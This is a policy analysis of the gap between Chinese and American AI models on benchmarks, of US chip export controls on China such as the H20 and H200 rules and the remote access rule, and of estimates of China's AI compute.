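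A single ability number also hides a model's uneven abilities. CAISI's formula assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply, and CAISI says it chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well. Epoch's index adds a slope for each benchmark, because some benchmarks separate models more sharply than others. But if a model is excellent at programming and poor at puzzles, both methods can only average the two. CAISI partly deals with this by estimating hacking ability separately, and on that measure GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was released only four months earlier.

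Test conditions can also affect the scores. CAISI gives every model the same token budget and the same software for working through long tasks, which may disadvantage models that need more tokens. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower until CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai. Statistical error matters less. CAISI's estimate of V4 Pro's ability has a margin of error of 28 points either way. American models gained about 460 points in the eight and a half months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, so 28 points is about two weeks of progress at that pace.

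### Other estimates

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the lag in hacking ability because that is how long defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model that does what only closed models can do now. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. The low end comes from 70 short tasks with five attempts at each. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models from four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

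The high end comes from longer attacks on simulated company networks. One of them takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been the best at hacking. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it is bad at hacking or at long jobs. The Chinese models were cheaper to run, at about $46 per attempt at a network for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4 Pro, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5.

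AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat the jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. A joint British and American test of Kimi K3 soon gave that warning some support. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while leading American models averaged 76.2%.

Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. This roughly compares China with the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date when the leading model was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months, slightly more than the three months it found for 2023 to October 2025.

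The four-month estimate depends on the words "not clearly better". Epoch repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and recalculated the index, and it counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it won in at least 5% of these trials. When Epoch required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points on the index, and Epoch has found that the frontier rises by about 14 points a year. At that rate, 8 points is almost seven months of progress, so four months is a generous estimate.

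The lag was larger on hacking alone. Epoch AI's summary of its findings, *Open-weight models*, put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October 2026. It also gave a lag of about seven months on following the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs.

Mozilla, the nonprofit that makes the Firefox browser, reached a figure close to Epoch's using data from METR, a research nonprofit. METR rates models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured by how many hours the tasks take a human. Mozilla estimates that closed models manage tasks of 8 to 12 hours and that open-weight models reach the same length 4.4 months later, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. Mozilla also found that task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, which would eventually close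 the gap. On scaling01's trend lines for Epoch's index, by contrast, Chinese models never catch up. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy.

The most recent estimate is shorter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis to calculate how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, were behind the closed frontier on December 3. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese one, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind, about three months further back.

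Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI reported a 2.7% gap between the leading American and Chinese models on human-preference rankings. People compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's rating. The 2.7% is a difference in ratings, so it does not measure how much less capable the Chinese model is or how many months it lags. If the top rating is around 1,500, the gap is about 40 points, and on the usual Elo scale voters would choose the American model about 56% of the time, a small advantage. But voters mostly judge answers to everyday questions, and they may like the answers of a model several months older just as much.

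### Why the estimates differ

Several analysts have measured how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lags, with different results. CAISI found a lag of eight months, and AISI found five months on its short hacking tasks. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb found a lag of 2.2 months on the Artificial Analysis index, because V4 Pro had the same score as Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model's release date is the same in each estimate, so the differences come from the tests and from how each analyst matched the scores.

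The Artificial Analysis index heavily weights tasks that businesses pay for. By scaling01's count, agent work and short programming problems make up 58% of it, so it is a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on that index in July. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch's index, which scaling01 calculated from the first results.

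Open-weight models have gained most in coding. Doubleword's *Prediction* measured their lag on 18 sets of scores from Artificial Analysis and found that in coding it had fallen from 15 months to one or two. The average over all 18 stayed just under five months, because the lag grew moderately on most of the others. An index that gives a lot of weight to coding will therefore show China catching up, even if the lag elsewhere is stable or growing.

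The claim that China had already caught up depended on which benchmarks were counted. In July, *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* put the gap at "zero months, zero weeks, and zero days", citing Moonshot's own results and outside tests such as those of Artificial Analysis. Moonshot had published scores for its K3 model on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and none tested hacking, biology or very long documents. K3 still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. The results support little beyond a claim of near-equality in programming. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people keep describing China as catching up, although evaluations have consistently put its models months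 behind.

Public tests can also overstate a model's skill, because their questions and answers circulate online and developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. Developers can also train on similar tasks, which can raise scores more than the underlying skill. Epoch thinks its estimate of the lag may be too low for this reason, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

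American developers also practise for tests, so this practice makes the lag look too short only if Chinese developers do it more. Private tests may also measure something different, such as the ability to handle unfamiliar kinds of problems. Even so, CAISI and the 17-benchmark analysis both found a longer lag on private tests, and users choosing a model for new work care about unfamiliar problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), a widely read AI commentator, thought K3 probably did better on benchmarks than in practice. In *On Kimi K3*, he estimated that it was at least four months behind, with six as his best guess. For general ability in mid-2026, the evidence supports a lag of six to eight months better than one of two or three.

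Unreleased models could make the true lag longer. Most estimates compare models that the public can use, and American companies sometimes hold back their best. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, and from April 7 the company gave it only to selected outside organisations. Chinese developers may also have stronger unreleased models, although their known closed models are not evidence of a hidden lead. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max, for instance, scored slightly below the open-weight Kimi K2.6 on Epoch's index.

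All the estimates so far measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. After a large American advance, Chinese developers can need much longer than that to match the best current American model. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's estimated score in March 2027, 11 months after its limited release. Moonshot's own trend line gave a shorter wait of about eight and a half months. Chinese developers could also match each American model about half a year late and never reach parity, so ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming's forecast of parity no earlier than 2029 or 2030 is compatible with all of these measurements.

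Estimates also date quickly. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world in July but ninth by mid-September, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Mozilla's data, which stopped at September 1, had the best open-weight model three points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index. In November the gap was 18 points, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Part of the change came from a revision of the index, which added tests on which Chinese models do worse. The same article forecasts that the lag could reach nine months because of tighter access to chips and to American models' outputs.

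An 18-point gap and Raschka's lag of 93 days can both be right. Together they imply that the best American score rose by about 18 points in roughly three months, so a three-month lag in late 2026 is a much larger gap in ability than it would have been in a slower year. Raschka's figure is probably too low for general ability, because it uses the Artificial Analysis scores, which had put K3 several months closer to the frontier than Epoch's index did.

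## How the US chip rules work

Washington's main tool for keeping Chinese developers behind is control over the chips they use to train and run models. Washington introduced the first broad restrictions in October 2022 and has revised them several times since, tightening some and loosening others. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* compares export controls to the US tax code because both are complex and constantly revised. Most of the chip rules, however, depend on how fast a chip is, where it is going and who will use it.

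### Licenses and foreign-made chips

A company cannot ship a product that needs an export license until the government gives permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, issues the licenses for AI chips. Whether a company needs a license may depend on the product, the destination, the intended use or the buyer. In late November 2026, for example, the government blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that it suspects of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The listing essentially blocks shipments to the company.

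How much a license requirement restricts trade depends on how officials review applications. Under a presumption of denial, they expect to refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the particular buyer, product and use without presuming an answer. The choice of policy also affects how many companies apply. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved Nvidia's H200 chip from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) estimated that the bureau would receive about 100 more applications a year.

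Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, so a chip could travel from Taiwan to China without entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to chips made abroad if the manufacturer used certain American technology or software, or factory equipment derived from them. Nearly all advanced chip factories depend on such equipment. The National Law Review (2026) explains that a chip also stays under US control after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server.

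The same legal reach lets the US government stop foreign factories from making advanced chips for Chinese designers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires factories to presume that certain advanced processors are restricted data center chips unless they can show otherwise. In November 2026, BIS made that presumption harder to overcome when the designer is Chinese. Separate rules, including BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), restrict chipmaking equipment and the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

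### How the rules measure a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits it performs about half as many operations, 989 trillion, but its TPP is almost the same (989 × 16 = 15,824). Multiplying by the bit length therefore prevents a company from making a chip look slower by quoting its speed in a different number format. If the formats give different TPPs, the rules use the highest.

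The October 2022 rule used the same calculation but did not yet use the name. Exporting a chip to China required a license if the chip scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, then its main AI chip, scored 4,992 and could exchange data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so the rule covered it.

Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could avoid it by changing its chips to fail one. It made the A800, an A100 with its link slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, and later the H800, an H100 with the same change. Both calculated as fast as the American versions. The H800's 8-bit speed was more than three times the 4,800 threshold, but Nvidia could still sell it to China without a license. The slower link was a real handicap, since developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly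 exchange results.

In October 2023 BIS closed this route by dropping the link speed from the test. In its place it put performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes. Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its processor in square millimetres. (The calculation counts only silicon made with modern, three-dimensional transistors.) The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) set two levels of control for data center chips:

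| Level | TPP | Performance density | Treatment of exports to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 4,800 or more | any | License, presumption of denial |
| Higher | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License, presumption of denial |
| Lower | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |

At the lower level, exporters had to notify BIS, which had 25 days to review the sale and could require a license. Chips meant for other uses, such as gaming, were exempt from the controls if their TPP was below 4,800.

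BIS added density because a buyer could otherwise replace one large restricted chip with several small unrestricted ones. Suppose Nvidia cut the H100's design into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold. But the H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4, and each smaller chip would have the same density because TPP and area would both fall by three quarters. All four would still need a license because each would have a TPP above 1,600 and a density above 5.92.

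Nvidia responded with the H20, which performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, and its processor is as large as the H100's, so its density is about 2.9. The first lower-level row of the table covers a chip of that density only if its TPP is at least 2,400, which is 32 more than the H20's. The second row covers a TPP of 2,368, but only at a density of at least 3.2. The H20 therefore avoided both levels, and Nvidia did not have to notify BIS before selling it.

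The chips compare as follows, along with two that later rules brought into play:

| Chip | 8-bit operations (trillions per second) | TPP | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 |
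| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | about 900 | 6,000 |

The 2023 rule also extended the license requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate, because BIS had seen reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. The same requirement applied to companies from Macau and from the other countries under a US arms embargo, a group of 22 that includes Russia and Iran. Exporters now also needed a license to ship the higher-level chips to many other countries that BIS considered possible transit points, although BIS would generally approve those applications.

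### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the license requirement to the whole world. Its AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies such as Britain and Japan could buy chips fairly freely, while China and other embargoed countries remained under a presumption of denial. Most other countries received a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, and could get more through data center operators that BIS had approved.

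The rule also contained the first US export control on model weights. BIS exempted open-weight models because anyone could already download them. The control applied to closed-weight models (Hogan Lovells, 2025) trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but only if they were stronger than the best open-weight model. Chinese developers could therefore have loosened the control on American models by publishing a strong enough open-weight model.

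None of this took effect in practice. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025). Days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Officials did not formally repeal the rule, including its control on model weights, until November 2026.

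In the intervening eighteen months, companies in countries such as Singapore could buy advanced chips for their data centers without a license and rent them to Chinese customers. Reuters describes this as a gap that let data center capacity multiply there. The announcement also left exporters unsure whether the 2023 license requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still applied. BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026, that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

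### The H20 ban and its reversal

BIS can restrict a product without publishing a new rule by telling a company in writing that the product needs a license. In April 2025 it did this with Nvidia's H20, which the published thresholds did not cover. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025), the government told Nvidia that buyers might use the chip in a Chinese supercomputer or divert it to one, and that the license requirement would last "for the indefinite future". The restriction also covered AMD's MI308.

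Like the H100-equivalent, TPP leaves out memory, so it makes the H20 look much less useful for running models than it is. The H100 calculates almost seven times faster, but the H20 has more memory bandwidth, so it can move data between its memory and processor more quickly. When a model writes an answer, the chip often spends more time fetching weights from memory than calculating with them. To account for this, the April restriction covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed.

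The ban lasted about three months. In July 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia and AMD resume sales, and the following month the two companies agreed to pay the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, objected in a letter to the commerce secretary, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* (2025). He cited Tencent's reported use of H20s to train its Hunyuan-Large model. He said the training had probably required enough computing power to count as a supercomputer under US rules, which was the use the ban was meant to prevent. Some members of Congress also worried that President Trump was negotiating the terms of US export controls with China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*.

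### The January 2026 rule for the H200

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's TPP. The rule that followed on January 15 kept the license requirement but moved applications from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,920. Nvidia's newer Blackwell data center chips, such as the B200, exceed both limits.

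To get case-by-case review, an exporter has to meet a long list of conditions. The main ones concern quantity, testing and the customer:

- The total TPP of a product exported to China may not exceed 50% of the total shipped to American customers since the product's launch. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, for example, China could receive up to 500,000.
- The exports must not delay any American order for advanced chips or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
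- An independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States has to test each shipment there and confirm the chips' specifications. It may test a sample.
- The exporter must certify that the chips are not for military use and must describe the buyer's security and customer checks. It also has to list any remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

The volume cap prevents Nvidia from selling chips designed only for China, as it did with the H800 and H20. Each product's quota depends on its own American sales, so a chip sold only in China would have a quota of zero. BIS also limited the policy to chips that were already on sale in the United States when it published the rule.

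Another condition applies when the buyer is a cloud company. Neither the company nor its customers may transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named on the license, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this means a startup that rents H200s from a Chinese cloud company would need BIS's permission to publish its model's weights.

The testing requirement also determines how the government collects its 25% share of sales. Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must enter the US before they can go to China. On January 14, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on advanced chips such as the H200, aimed at those passing through the US (The Star, *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*, 2026). The government collects the tariff when the chips arrive for testing (Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues, *U.S.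 Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy*, 2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the payment is a tariff on imports.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centers abroad. For example, it would review a sale of H200s to Alibaba case by case if the chips were for a data center in China, but would probably refuse the sale if they were for Alibaba's own data center in Malaysia.

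### How many chips the government approved

Licensing decisions are normally confidential, but on November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish them. From December 2025 through May 2026, companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868 of them, about 26%. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent and an MI325X as about 1.3, so delivering all the approved chips would give Chinese companies at least 880,000 H100-equivalents.

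The largest published approvals went to internet companies. Tencent received permission for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000 and Baidu for 43,000, while the carmaker BYD received permission for 4,000, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says have links to China's military. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) adds about 150,000 for ByteDance and almost 100,000 for the ride-hailing company DiDi. Several buyers had orders for exactly 75,000 chips, and the figure appears for both Nvidia and AMD chips. This suggests officials limited the size of each order, although the published rule contains no such limit.

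Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the chips went to companies on the Pentagon's list, and questioned whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the risks. The department replied that its licensing followed the January rule, which added significant security requirements, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). The data include the department's decisions without the reasons for them, so they cannot settle the dispute.

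The approvals show what the US government was willing to allow, but they are also a poor guide to how much compute China gained, because an approved chip may not have arrived. The orders that Mathur lists are marked "not shipped" in the records. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told the House committee that "very few" H200s had gone to China, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. Nvidia has since said it stopped these shipments.

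### The remote access rule

A Chinese company can use American chips without importing them by renting time on chips in another country's data center. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) knew of the practice by October 2023, when it asked cloud providers for comments on possible rules. It did not issue any until November 16, 2026, when it announced one in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The rule took effect on November 19. BIS issued it days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, following scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

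An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that gives companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. The rule covers data centers anywhere outside the United States, including in allied countries. BIS will review applications case by case.

The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 758 H100s at 15,832 TPP each, which matches the figure of about 750 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This limit is low, since DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s, almost three times as many chips, to train V3, a model that was cheap to train by frontier standards. The Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice the computing power of this limit without a license, as a small order.

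According to BIS, the rules before November required a license if a Chinese company bought the chips or rented more than half of a data center's computing power. A Chinese company could therefore rent 4,000 of the 10,000 H100s in a data center without a license. Under the new rule, the limit without a license is about 758 H100s, regardless of the center's size.

BIS counts "linked" data centers, which share resources and workloads, as one. A Chinese developer could apparently still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected centers. It could use the chips to serve customers or run separate experiments, but if it connected them to train one large model, the centers would count as linked.

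### What suppliers and data centers have to check

The license requirement depends on what the exporter knows. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" in US export law includes being aware that something is very likely. An exporter therefore cannot avoid the requirement by not asking obvious questions. BIS expects exporters to find out whether a data center checks who owns its customers and to keep records of the answers. If the center will not or cannot provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that an exporter who does not will be presumed to know of a prohibited use.

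The checks have to go beyond the data center's direct customers. A Singaporean startup that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company would also trigger the requirement.

A data center operator also needs a license for chips it already has, even those it bought years ago, if it takes on enough Chinese business to cross the threshold. Operators already above the threshold on November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. American operators of foreign data centers are not exempt.

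BIS exempted data centers that provide computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", meaning software that only ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content. Software that generates new content does not qualify, and the exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS. ByteDance could presumably keep running TikTok's video recommendations on rented American chips abroad, but could not use the exemption to train its Doubao models.

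The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will divert them. The requirement applies whatever the buyer intends to do with the chips. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. BIS can add more countries, but in July 2026 it allowed the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies there to receive advanced chips without licenses.

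### The dispute over legal authority

Lawyers doubt that BIS has the power to impose the whole rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it control the movement of goods, software and technology. A company that rents computing time receives none of these, because the chips stay in the data center. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations. BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to cloud computing. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law.

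BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and presents it as a condition on chips rather than on cloud services. Its regulations have long treated a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer that can require a license. On this reading, an operator that starts renting chips to a Chinese company has transferred them, even though the chips have not moved.

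The argument is strongest for new shipments, since BIS routinely restricts exports according to how the buyer will use them. It is weaker for a foreign operator that already owns its chips, keeps them in the same building and only accepts a new customer. The 90-day deadline for existing arrangements looks most open to challenge. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition an operator would break by continuing without a license. The rule also does not define the "significant" computing power that triggers the license requirement, though BIS appears to mean the 12 million threshold.

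The dispute may also have divided the government. BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. This is an unusual statement from the agency that issued the rule, and WilmerHale takes it as a sign of disagreement between agencies. Congress could remove most of the legal doubt by passing the Remote Access Security Act. Until then, a data center operator that challenged the rule in court could quote BIS's earlier advice to support its case.

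## Where China's computing power comes from

Chip rules can slow Chinese developers only to the extent that they depend on American chips. Chinese companies get compute in four ways: they import foreign chips legally, buy smuggled ones, buy Chinese-designed chips, and rent chips in data centers abroad. Nobody has a complete count, and estimates from 2026 range from under 3 million H100-equivalents to about 6 million.

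### A count from April 2026

In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the four sources separately and added them up. (ChinaTalk is a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.) For each source it gave a middle estimate and a range that it was 90% confident contained the true figure:

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
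| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

Legal imports are the easiest to count, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, but each counts as 0.15 of an H100, so together they are equivalent to about 224,000 H100s. H20s make up three quarters of the legally imported chips but less than half of their compute. The conversion leaves out memory, though, and according to ChinaTalk, an H20 is arguably better than an H100 for running models.

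Huawei supplied most of the Chinese-designed chips: about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the more powerful 910Cs, together equivalent to 700,000 H100s. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, came next with 470,000 chips, but these are much weaker and add only 70,500 H100-equivalents. Eight smaller companies, including Cambricon and Baidu's chip business, supplied the remaining 133,000.

ChinaTalk could not use company reports to count smuggled and rented chips, so it estimated them with Monte Carlo simulations. In this method, an analyst gives each unknown a range of plausible values, and a computer draws from those ranges many thousands of times and tallies the results. The results depend heavily on the analyst's ranges. For example, ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after prosecutors brought a single case. For rented chips, the largest unknown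 was the size of one cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in the Malaysian state of Johor. The simulation also included a multiplier for undiscovered clusters.

The range for the total is probably too wide. Its ends match the sums of the four low figures and the four high ones, which would be right only if ChinaTalk had erred in the same direction on every source. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel.

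ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* estimated China's computing power from how much its AI services need. It found that answering users' requests keeps about 237,000 H100-equivalents running at any moment. Deployed chips are busy about 55% of the time, so companies need about 431,000 of them. Training adds 128,000, for a total of about 558,000. The analysis then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China owns or rents are working at a given moment, which implies that it owns or rents 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

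The match between the two analysts' results is weak evidence, even though they did not compare them until they had finished. The 20% figure came from conversations and common estimates, and ChinaTalk gave a plausible range of 10% to 30%. The total would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. The calculation also allows for idle chips twice, once at 55% and again at 20%.

An official figure gives some support to ChinaTalk's count of the computing power inside China. A reader of the April article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). That equals about 1.6 million H100s if officials were counting 16-bit operations, which is close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million excluding rented chips, but only 800,000 if they were counting 8-bit operations.

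The April count included burned-out chips, which inflated it, but it also left out ordinary graphics cards. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design cards in 2026 to use for AI, because the cards fall just under the export limits.

### Why later estimates are higher

In October, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put China's compute much higher, at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, rising to 8.8 million in 2027. These figures come from ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian article relaying the South China Morning Post. In November, ChinaTalk published estimates from a new model that rented chips were about a fifth of China's supply and that rented clusters held about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which together imply a total of about 6 million.

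| Estimate | Total | Rented | Smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April | 2.8 million | 1.03 million | 452,000 |
| Institute for Progress, October | 4.6 million | about 1 million | about 920,000 (a fifth of the total) |
| ChinaTalk, November | about 6 million (implied) | about 1.2 million | no figure |

The think tank's figure for the smuggled share comes from Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, which also put rented chips at nearly a quarter of the total. The three estimates are close on rented compute and differ almost entirely in the number of chips inside China, which is 1.8 million, 3.6 million and nearly 5 million respectively.

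Part of the increase is real growth, because the April count mostly stopped at the end of 2025, and in June 2025 for some small Chinese chipmakers. Smuggling explains another part, since the Institute for Progress assumed about twice as much of it. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of at most 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026. If a B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, as the similar B200 does, that is at most 400,000 H100-equivalents. Legal imports and Chinese-designed chips together are about 1.3 million higher in the October estimate than in the April one, which is more than new Huawei chips would explain, so the two estimates probably also differ in what they count.

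ChinaTalk's own figures for rented chips do not fit together well either. ChinaTalk calculated from Epoch AI's data that sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam, with probably Chinese tenants, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. That growth is hard to reconcile with a total that rose only from just over a million in April to 1.2 million in November, so the April figure was probably too high.

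By any of these estimates, China has a small share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI used customs and production data to estimate where chips have gone since 2022. By June 2026, China had received 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the computing power, because its chips were weaker than average, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. The United States had received 72% of the power over the whole period and 78% in the first half of 2026 alone. ChinaTalk's April total for China was about 14% of the world's supply, which it took to be 20 million H100-equivalents. Without the chips rented abroad, China's share was 9%, in line with Epoch's result.

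### How much smuggling goes undetected

American export law applies to smuggled chips, but selling them inside China is legal, so they are sold openly there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines a calculation of chips leaving legitimate supply chains with one of chips for sale in China.

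For the first, Epoch listed the cases in indictments and news investigations. They allege that about 157,000 chips, worth 282,000 H100-equivalents, were diverted or went missing. Some allegations may be false, and some chips may never have reached China. Other smuggling has never come to light. The calculation is roughly

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

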